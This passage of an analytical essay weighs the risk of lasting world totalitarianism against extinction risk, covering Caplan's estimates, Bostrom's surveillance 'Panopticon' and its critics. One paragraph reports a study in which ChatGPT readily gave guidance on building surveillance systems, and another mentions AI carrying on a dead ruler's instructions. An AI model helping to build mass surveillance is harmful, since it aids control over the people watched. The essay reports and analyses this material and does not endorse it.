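Stalin and Mao attacked fewer countries and ruled until they died. Their successors then softened the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin, which demoralised the party. The colleagues who removed him stopped the criticism but didn't bring back mass murder. As they aged, they found it harder to replace themselves with reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate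 reforms, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle after Mao's death in 1976, privatised farming in all but name, and turned a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders lost the will to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, largely because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials could see the difference best. He doesn't think the systems' failures explain the change, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A regime can hide the comparison with freer countries by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but it then learns nothing from its rivals and eventually falls so far behind that those rivals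 can overthrow it at little risk.

Caplan admits that this is a small sample, in which the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. Political scientists have since studied autocracies in general, and their results suggest that succession is a weaker check than one might hope. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) report that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that a leader's death in office is especially unlikely to bring change. Frantz explains in Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* that many members of the elite have taken part in repression or corruption, and they support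 a successor because they fear prosecution under a new regime.

The ruling parties of the Soviet Union and China survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but ruled less cruelly afterwards. That made an enormous difference to the people living under them, but it didn't free them from the regime. North Korea's rulers have handed power from father to son twice, and 80,000 Hours put the dynasty's age at 76 years so far.

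Succession is more dangerous for some regimes than for others. Dictatorships built around one person collapse more often than other dictatorships, according to Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*. Where no rules govern the succession, factions gather around rival candidates and their fighting can bring the regime down, a possibility that oiip's *Succession* discusses for Erdoğan's Turkey. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues studied all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution were especially durable. These revolutionary regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for the rest, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020). These findings suggest that a world regime with a disciplined ruling party would be more worrying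 than one led by a lone strongman.

### Why a world regime might last longer

A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies and no richer neighbours that made it look bad by comparison. It could also survive stagnation. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help it, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes threaten the regime.

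Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, reviews evidence that protests, coups and democratic transitions spread from country to country, as they did in the Arab Spring. Randahl also finds that a regime becomes less likely to fall as it ages. A world regime would face its early, riskiest years without any neighbour from which revolt could spread.

Totalitarian rule may be able to last without complete unification. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian empires divide the world, and officials who look abroad see only the same misery. The empires' permanent war also keeps ideological fervour alive. Caplan thinks such a world could last provided no province broke away and liberalised, since one free and prosperous country would make all the others look bad.

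That leaves succession. Caplan expects better surveillance of the public to add little, because terror already kept the public quiet, and the people who undid these regimes were sceptics at the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify those sceptics before they were promoted. Life extension could make the problem disappear, since Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat and might still be ruling today if medicine had kept them in good health. (AI systems that carry on a dead ruler's instructions are a more recent suggestion.)

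A world government created as a safeguard could also fail at that job if it became totalitarian, because people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. This fear is part of the reason Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Totalitarian states are good at problems that they take seriously and can solve by brute force. Stalin, for example, got nuclear weapons remarkably fast. But a totalitarian world government could overlook a new pathogen because no official dared to mention it.

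### Caplan's estimates and Clare's

Caplan estimates the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. He also estimates how that probability would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
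| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's two estimates for genetic screening differ by whether parents or the government control it. Parents want different things, so if they choose for themselves, he expects healthier and cleverer children who are about as varied as people are now. A government could use the same technology to breed conformity and keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party. Who controls screening changes his estimate of the risk threefold, whereas the number of countries changes it 250-fold.

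If a totalitarian world government means that only one country is left, Caplan's estimates imply about a 20% chance that the world will unify within 1,000 years, though he doesn't state this figure. Nearly all of the 5% must then come from futures in which the number of countries falls to one, and he puts the probability of totalitarianism in those futures at 25%.

He readily says that all of these figures are guesses. In an August 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people thought, but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

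In a 2024 problem profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare estimates a 25% chance that technology, especially AI, will make it possible to entrench a regime, a 25% chance that somebody then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, over roughly the next century. If the same risk recurred in each of ten centuries, the total would be about 3%, not far from Caplan's 5%.

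The agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence. When David Althaus, who researches risks from malevolent leaders, discussed the profile online, he quoted its estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower than the present one. Clare's 5% chance of success also assumes that the rest of the world would resist, which couldn't happen under a world government. If that raised the chance of success to 50%, the total would be about 3% in a single century.

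Althaus thinks the profile relies too much on resistance even now, because autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He roughly estimates that autocracies produce 20–25% of the world's output and that a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future. He puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime ends up with part of the future at perhaps above 1%, much higher than the chance that one ends up with all of it. If he is right, keeping many independent countries limits the damage from totalitarianism but does not prevent it.

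### When unification would be worth the risk

Suppose that lasting totalitarian rule and extinction are both total losses, and that unification removes every risk of extinction. Caplan puts the chance of lasting totalitarian rule at 25% with unification and 0.1% without it. A unified world then keeps 75% of the future's expected value, while a divided world keeps (1 − r) × 0.999, where r is its risk of extinction. Unification is therefore worth having only if r is above about 25%.

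This is the risk over the whole thousand years, equivalent to just under 3% a century. The bioterrorism example's risk of 1% a century adds up to about 10% over a millennium, which is much too low to justify unification. A constant risk of 5% a century adds up to 40%, which is more than enough.

The result is sensitive to what one assumes. Each row below changes one assumption of the basic case.

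| Assumption | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 25% |
| A world that doesn't unify now still runs Caplan's overall 5% risk | 21% |
| Unification only halves the risk of extinction | 40% |
| Totalitarian rule is as bad as a good future is good | 50% |
| Some of the 25% comes from conquest (see below) | 17% |
| A thousand-year regime has a 10% chance of being permanent | 2.5% |

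The basic case treats the 25% as the effect of unifying, but Caplan offers it as the probability of totalitarian rule *given* that one country is left. The two numbers could differ, because a totalitarian power that conquered everyone else would also leave one country, and unification would not have made it totalitarian. Out of 100 futures with a single country, 25 would be totalitarian. If 10 of those 25 came about through conquest by a totalitarian power, the other 90 futures unified voluntarily and 15 of them became totalitarian. Governments that chose to unite would then run a risk of 15 in 90, or about 17%.

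Caplan would make this correction small, because he expects a world government to begin democratically or not at all. He doubts that any country could keep a decisive new technology to itself long enough to subdue the rest. A shared cause is harder to rule out, since a terrible crisis might make people willing both to accept a world government and to follow a totalitarian movement. In that case, the risk would be lower than 25% for governments that united calmly and higher for those that united in a panic.

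The last row of the table makes by far the largest difference. Caplan's estimate covers regimes that last a thousand years *or more*, and the basic case treats them all as eternal. But if humanity recovered after a thousand years, the regime would be one of Ord's dark ages, and would have lasted only a millionth of the time Earth may stay habitable.

Nobody has observed anything like a thousand-year-old regime, and the record of ordinary states gives only a hint of how likely one would be to last for ever. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) plotted countries from 1900 to 2021 on two axes, one running from autocracy to democracy and the other reflecting a trade-off between elections and civil liberties. They measured how long each country stayed in roughly the same place. Most stays were short and a few were very long,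 and their lengths followed a power law with an exponent close to 1. With that exponent, the chance of staying at least *t* years is about 1/*t*, and stays have no finite average length.

The short lives of the Nazi and Soviet regimes are therefore not evidence that such regimes have a natural lifespan. Under the same law, though, an arrangement that has lasted a thousand years has only one chance in a thousand of reaching a million. This extrapolation is speculative, since it rests on 122 years of data, all from a world of competing states. Uhlig and colleagues also find that the stability of different regimes varies by period. Extreme autocracies became very stable between 1960 and 1990 and less so afterwards, and democracies were the only regimes that stayed stable throughout. A world regime with new means of control might not follow any historical law. Still, treating a thousand years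 as eternity requires justification, and Caplan argues only that such a regime could last a long time.

### When fear of catastrophe is the cause

Caplan gives two reasons why independent countries might unite. First, the European Union got about halfway to a regional government without conquest, and he expects other regions to copy it. Second, he expects people to conclude that some dangers are too big for any one country to handle. A world environmental agency strong enough to do its job, for example, would have to run much of its members' economic policy, and might gradually become a government.

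Totalitarian movements have always held that the present state of things is intolerable and that only great sacrifices can put it right. A widespread belief that humanity is about to destroy itself would suit such a movement well. Caplan's "particularly scary scenario" is that exaggerated fears of doom become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. (The investor Peter Thiel has since built a public argument on a similar warning.)

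Using the figures above, suppose leaders put the risk of extinction at 30% when it is really 5%. They unify because they believe this will raise the expected value of the future from 0.70 to 0.75, but it actually lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75.

Caplan is arguing against exaggeration, and he accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He still thinks that history favours moderation and inaction, because countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich while countries that waged total war on it often starved. But poverty is a poor guide to extinction, because a country that chooses the wrong policy against poverty can watch its neighbours and change course, while nobody could learn from doing too little about a pathogen that killed everyone. Also, not every warning of doom leads towards a world state.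 A reader of Caplan's Econlib post remarked that the people who watch for asteroids were asking for telescopes and computers costing a few tens of millions of dollars.

### The case for a world authority

After the Second World War, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures called for a world state because they thought nothing else could prevent a nuclear war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, traces the idea from then to the political scientists who have revived it. When one country deals with a shared danger, every country benefits but that country alone bears the burden, so each waits for another to act. A world government could make them all contribute. Deterrence has prevented nuclear war so far, but it would have to keep working through every crisis for as long as rival states have nuclear weapons. Alexander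 Wendt, one of the scholars the essay discusses, thinks looser cooperation doesn't solve this, because a great power can ignore it and go to war.

*Singleton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the argument to other existential risks. A single government could respond to a pandemic with one strategy instead of differing national priorities, and could conceivably regulate synthetic biology everywhere. The post weighs these gains against the risk of a stable world tyranny. It tentatively reads history more hopefully than Caplan does, suggesting that dictatorships don't seem very stable and that regimes that survive their first few generations of leaders seldom deteriorate severely.

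One reader of the post doubts that the gains would be so large, because a world government would still face secession, revolution, ethnic conflict and terrorism, and might simply turn wars between states into civil wars. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in a Cato Institute essay that a tyrannical world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would have little to deter it from using them on a rebellious city. These objections affect the break-even risk, which would be 40% if unification only halved the risk of extinction.

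Somin supports free trade and open borders, but objects to a world state largely because nobody could leave it. Emigration has saved millions of people from bad governments, and it gives every government a reason to treat its citizens well. Kant similarly feared that a world state would become a tyranny with no outside power to remove it and nowhere for its opponents to flee, and he settled for a confederation of sovereign states.

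Daniel Deudney, another of the scholars in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, replies to Kant that a world government would have no foreign threat, which governments often use to justify conscription, censorship and martial law. It could therefore remain a small federal republic that stops its members from making war and leaves most other matters to them. This is a good point, and it agrees with Orwell's observation that hostile empires help keep one another in power. It applies less well to a government whose purpose is to catch terrorists, because such a government would always have enemies, and they could be hiding in anyone's home.

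Somin thinks great powers could get the same protection without a common government. A handful of them produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, and each knows that an agreement would collapse without it, which discourages free riding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much to protect the ozone layer without a world state. This approach suits problems that a few large countries cause. Bioterrorism is harder to prevent this way because one badly policed laboratory in a small country could be enough to enable an attack, although the great powers could put strong pressure on that country to accept inspections.

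A federal or limited authority lies between a treaty and a unitary state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would remove four-fifths of the risk of extinction and carry a 5% risk of permanent totalitarian rule. The break-even risk of extinction is then about 6%, compared with 25% for a unitary state that removes all of the risk. The limited authority is better than the unitary state at any level of extinction risk. Clare's profile recommends research into which risks need a global institution and which ones individual states can handle.

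The invented 5% assumes that the limits hold. Somin doubts that they would, because central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially in emergencies. He also worries that a democratic world government might not stay democratic. If it had a 1% chance of falling to a dictator in any year, he calculates, the chance over a century would be 37%. It would actually be 63%, since 37% is the chance that democracy survives. (This is the risk of dictatorship of any kind, including one that people later overthrow. Somin puts the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two of unification at "far less than 50 percent".)

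If all the world's countries united today, just over half of the founding members would be autocracies. There were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Waiting for more countries to become democratic may not help, since the world is more democratic in 2100 than it was in 2023 in only 45% of Randahl's simulations.

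If a federal authority had an even chance of becoming a unitary state, for which Caplan puts the risk of totalitarian rule at 25%, its overall risk of totalitarian rule would be 15%. Founding it would then be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above about 18%, three times the threshold that would apply if its limits were certain to hold.

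## Universal surveillance to prevent mass destruction

To stop terrorists, a world authority must be able to find them, and a plot to release a pathogen could begin in any garage. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks how much power governments would need to prevent such plots reliably. To show what this might involve, it describes a system in which everyone on Earth wears cameras and microphones around their neck.

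### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or an invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody could put a black ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

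Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb needs only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. To persuade them not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have left thousands of idle physicists guessing at the reason for it. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the rest, and the police execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

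The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world's current one, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

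"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom set this threshold well below existential catastrophe because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept a lot of it to prevent destruction on that scale. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

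He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes", as above |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear power can destroy its rival's whole arsenal by striking first |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |
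| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden fatal risk | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

For type 1, the danger depends on how easy an attack is relative to the harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

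### Four ways to stabilize the world

The hypothesis has several conditions, so humanity could escape its conclusion by stopping technological development, changing what people want, creating extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would amount to permanent stagnation, though he favours holding back particular lines of research.

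Changing people's motives might help with a handful of hostile states, but it would do little about weapons that are easy to make. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would take one willing attacker or a thousand to devastate civilization. Suppose each order of magnitude is equally likely for the number of attackers needed. Halving the number of would-be attackers reduces it by log10(2), or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, this prevents devastation in about 10% of cases, and if it covers six, in about 5%, which is the range Bostrom gives.

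More specific measures work against particular threats. Laboratories can vet their staff, and a few closely monitored companies can make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Bostrom recommends starting with measures like these. But they fail if a weapon's ingredients are as common as glass. The threat of punishment also doesn't deter someone who is willing to die.

That leaves policing and governance. Good enough policing stops the lone attacker whatever the weapon is, and a global institution that can overrule states stops them from striking first or refusing to cut emissions. The germ that kills billions requires both, because one country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to do so, even if it refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Together,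 he thinks, the two would stabilize the world against *most* vulnerabilities. (Domestic surveillance alone could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.)

In this argument, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could serve as the global institution, so a world state is not required.

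### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined system the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. (Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose.)
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
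3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, and can send an inspector, the police or a drone.
5. A person who keeps refusing to stop after several warnings may face arrest or another penalty.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them.

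Bostrom says that if the cost of surveillance fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He doesn't claim to know what it would actually cost.

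### What AI has done to the price of watching people

In 2019, the software in step 2 was the speculative part. Governments could collect far more data than they could examine, and the expense of examining it protected people. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of detectives investigating a murder in Los Angeles. They could go through the phone records of everyone in the area, but paying officials to do so would waste public money because almost all of those people have nothing to do with the case. People lose that protection if a language model can read the records for pennies.

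Drawing on an essay about location sharing, the magazine The Argument distinguishes surveillance, which tracks what people do, from spying, which works out what they intend. AI can do some of the interpretation that spying requires, and the latest models can work out where a photo was taken from the image alone. Preventing an attack depends on judging intent, because someone growing bacteria for a weapon may make the same hand movements as someone growing them for a school project.

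*From Democracies to Autocracies* (June 2026) reports that large-scale surveillance now requires far less money and labour than it used to, and that several US police departments have used AI to predict crime. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, increasingly paired with AI, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). That essay predicts systems that detect any rule violation and fine the offender immediately, and it warns of a chilling effect on democracy and social progress.

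It is also easy to get help building such systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests (60%), without any attempt to trick it. It treated designing camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software as routine technical work. The tests measured willingness to help, not how well the resulting systems would perform.

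Suppose an AI model analyzes one frame from each tag every ten seconds, each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. A year has about 3.15 million ten-second intervals, so the analysis would cost roughly $315 per person. Token prices would have to fall by more than half to bring this under Bostrom's $140, and the tags, data storage and officers would cost extra. But AI prices have been falling quickly. Money no longer looks like much of an obstacle, although one frame every ten seconds could easily miss what matters.

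Companies can refuse to take part in surveillance. WBUR (2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that the dispute cost the company its government contract and led to a legal battle over its designation as a national security threat. Such a refusal is a check on government surveillance, but a weak one if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere.

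This looks like one of the two routes Bostrom foresaw, in which society drifts towards total transparency because each step is convenient. But nobody designed the existing systems to find a few would-be mass murderers among eight billion people, which is much harder than fining someone for jaywalking.

### One dangerous person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A surveillance system that flagged all of them, but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, would flag about 8 million innocent people. Because dangerous people are so rare, only about one in every thousand people flagged would be dangerous.

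Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the police jailed them all, they would imprison a thousand innocent people for each real plotter. Bostrom guesses that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could flag only 0.01% of innocent people, which would still put 800,000 of them in prison.

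Further checks can greatly reduce the number. The table assumes that each check wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent people who reach it, and that the checks err independently.

| Number of checks | Innocent people still flagged | Dangerous people still flagged, if each check recognizes all of them | Dangerous people still flagged, if each check recognizes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
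| 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,480 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 5,832 |

Three checks clear nearly all innocent people. But if each check detects only 90% of dangerous people, the three together also clear more than 2,000 of them.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An amateur biologist with a garage full of culture dishes will look suspicious to the software, the officer and the inspector for the same reason. If a second check cleared only nine out of ten of the innocent people flagged by the first, 800,000 would remain under suspicion instead of 8,000.

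Continuous monitoring checks everyone repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of people each day, it produces 8 million false alarms daily. If these are also random, about 31% of humanity will trigger at least one in a year. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a world that could afford the tags could certainly afford. Losing ten minutes to a false alarm is also far better than losing years to prison. In this respect, constant surveillance is less harmful than jailing suspects on weak evidence, since officers can keep watching them instead.

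Missed plotters are the harder problem. Suppose each of the 8,000 makes one attempt, and a single success would kill billions. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the system can miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. A system that has to recognize unfamiliar plots is unlikely to be this good. A less reliable system could still be worth having against weapons that destroy one city at a time, because stopping 99% of 8,000 attacks would leave 80 ruined cities rather than thousands.

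### Who checks the checkers

In Bostrom's vignette, AI programs and human supervisors closely monitor the freedom officers. In a footnote, he suggests that the system could also send each suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and forward it to the authorities if at least ten voted to investigate. If each citizen had a 5% chance of voting against an innocent person, and they judged independently, about 3% of innocent clips would go forward. But all 100 citizens would see the same clip, so a misleading one could sway many of them, and their errors might not be independent. With 8 million clips a day, the panels would also need 800 million viewings a day, so everyone on Earth would have to review a clip about once every ten days.

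Panels like this might stop a vindictive officer but would do little against a government that rewrote the software. To guard against that, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties give permission, and each official sees only what the task requires. Suppose each of five parties has a 20% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If these chances are independent, the dictator has only a 0.03% chance of controlling all five, but if one election or coup would deliver all five together, the chance is 20%. Requiring unanimous permission also lets any one party shut down protection for the whole world by refusing.

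Bostrom admits that even a well-designed surveillance project might have flaws that appear only after years of normal operation, and that other governments might copy it without its democratic safeguards.

### A reason in favour, without a verdict

Bostrom says that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly offers no judgement on whether these measures would be desirable overall, though people often read the paper as a proposal to build the Panopticon.

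He also lists what could go wrong. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its beliefs on every part of life, since people with unpopular views could no longer stay anonymous. Even without persecution, people might become bland and conventional if they thought everything they did was on the record. Global governance could reduce useful competition between states, and its remoteness from ordinary people might lead it to drift away from the public interest. Worst of all, if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, the result could be a stable dystopia, in which the regime never allowed anyone to try an alternative and show that there was a better way to live.

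Whether surveillance is worth the risk depends partly on Bostrom's low bar for devastation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is vulnerable, that the resulting disaster would be an existential catastrophe in one case out of five, and that surveillance with global enforcement would prevent all of these disasters. Surveillance would then remove a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term prospects, it is worthwhile if it adds less than a 10% risk of permanent totalitarian rule. Caplan's guess for a world with a single country was 25%. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today would weigh the risk of totalitarian rule against a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths, and could reasonably accept it.

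Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because nobody could build a reliable surveillance system overnight and the warning might be only hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made tool for whoever came to power next.

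He adds that building universal surveillance in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse system that frightened governments would build in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that a system built calmly has a 10% chance of leading to totalitarian rule, and one built in a panic has a 30% chance. Building it now is then safer only if the chance of a panic would otherwise be above one in three. This assumes that governments with a calmly built system wouldn't make it harsher once frightened.

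### Is mass destruction getting easier?

In a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in technology were then saying they were, citing guns, germs, planes and hacking, but Hanson had seen no data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the deadliest weapons became far deadlier up to the hydrogen bomb, but that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader pointed out that someone who steals a bomb doesn't pay its development cost.

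The lack of a trend is a good reply to the claim that the danger is visibly growing. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of weapons up to 1933, for example.

Hanson also objects that the paper says little about the costs of governance, which Bostrom justifies by saying they are already well known. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new benefits should look equally hard for new costs, and he worries about basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios when equally extreme ones support the opposite conclusion. Shortly before, he had raised one such scenario, in which a world government might, like a person, commit suicide, and kill everyone in the process. At roughly the American suicide rate for individuals, about 13 per 100,000 a year, its chance of lasting 10,000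 years would be about 26%. The analogy is loose, because a government can't usually act on one person's despair, but no single decision could end a civilization of competing states in this way.

### Liberty as a source of safety

Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but still concludes that freedom is safer than a surveillance state. Some inventions protect against others, as vaccines do against germs. If every black ball has an invention that protects against it, the danger is drawing the black ball first. Tabarrok thinks this is less likely when many people draw at once.

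If an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and one antidote, drawing one at a time gives the black ball a 50% chance of coming out before the antidote. Drawing five at a time lowers that chance to about 28%, because the two come out together four times out of nine. But coming out together isn't really enough, since an attacker has to use a weapon only once, while an antidote has to reach billions of people. Bostrom also thinks some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may have no antidote.

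Tabarrok's argument about incentives seems stronger. A state can protect humanity only while it stays in power, so it has a reason to crush dissent, block inventions that would make anyone else rich or influential, and seek new weapons for itself. A government with the power to solve a problem may not use it well, and Tabarrok points to the many countries that subsidize farming at the expense of almost everyone else. A regime that watched everyone for safety could therefore end up both stagnant and dangerous.

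### Surveillance and the supply of attackers

The group of 8,000 dangerous people in the example can change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment in the policy journal that published Bostrom's paper, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces many of the people who would want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysics student in China, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she answers a message from aliens and invites them to invade.

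Ćirković fears that stronger surveillance could gradually become totalitarian and radicalize more people, who would make the world more vulnerable and seem to justify still more surveillance. He means this to add to Bostrom's framework, not refute it, and he recommends work on deradicalization. He also wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that people can recognize some black balls before they draw them.

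The evidence that surveillance increases the number of attackers consists of a novel and theories of totalitarianism, with no measurements. We can still calculate how large the increase would have to be for surveillance to backfire. If surveillance misses a fraction m of attackers and multiplies their number by k, the number who get through changes by a factor of k × m. A system that catches 99% of attackers lets more through only if it makes them more than a hundred times as common, which is hard to believe. One that catches half lets more through if it more than doubles their number, which is much easier to imagine. The risk of creating attackers is therefore mainly an argument against mediocre surveillance, which is the kind governments are most likely to get.

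### Who gets to choose

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to a small group of scholars deciding which risks are worth taking for everybody. In their view, the study of existential risk rests largely on unusual moral beliefs, such as that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe. People without those beliefs might weigh surveillance very differently. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on such policies before any government adopts them, partly because the public would bear the risks and partly because diverse groups tend to make better judgements.

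They call the Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is inaccurate because he gives no overall verdict. Their criticism of the list of policy implications at the top of his paper is stronger. There, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction would require worldwide real-time surveillance, but he doesn't mention any of the downsides. An aspiring autocrat could quote that sentence and leave out the rest of the paper.

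Cremer and Kemp also doubt that universal surveillance would work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they argue that the powerful states, armies and companies that would run the cameras are also the most likely to create catastrophic technologies. The US record isn't decisive, because the Panopticon would be far more thorough than anything the country has tried, but that record does put the burden of proof on those who expect near-perfect prevention.

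Their argument that emergencies are dangerous has better historical support. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of answering a crisis by seizing power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of the surveillance it permitted outlasted the crisis. One study they cite found that governments that used more emergency powers after natural disasters had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

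Similarly, Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would see a High-tech Panopticon as an overwhelmingly urgent priority. This casts doubt on the idea that democracy will keep surveillance within bounds, because a citizens' assembly that met a month after such attacks might well vote for the freedom tag. An assembly that met before any attacks would probably set stricter limits, but it might also refuse to build anything, because Bostrom thinks the will to act may never appear without undeniable evidence of the danger.

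## A single AI project and rule enforced by AI systems

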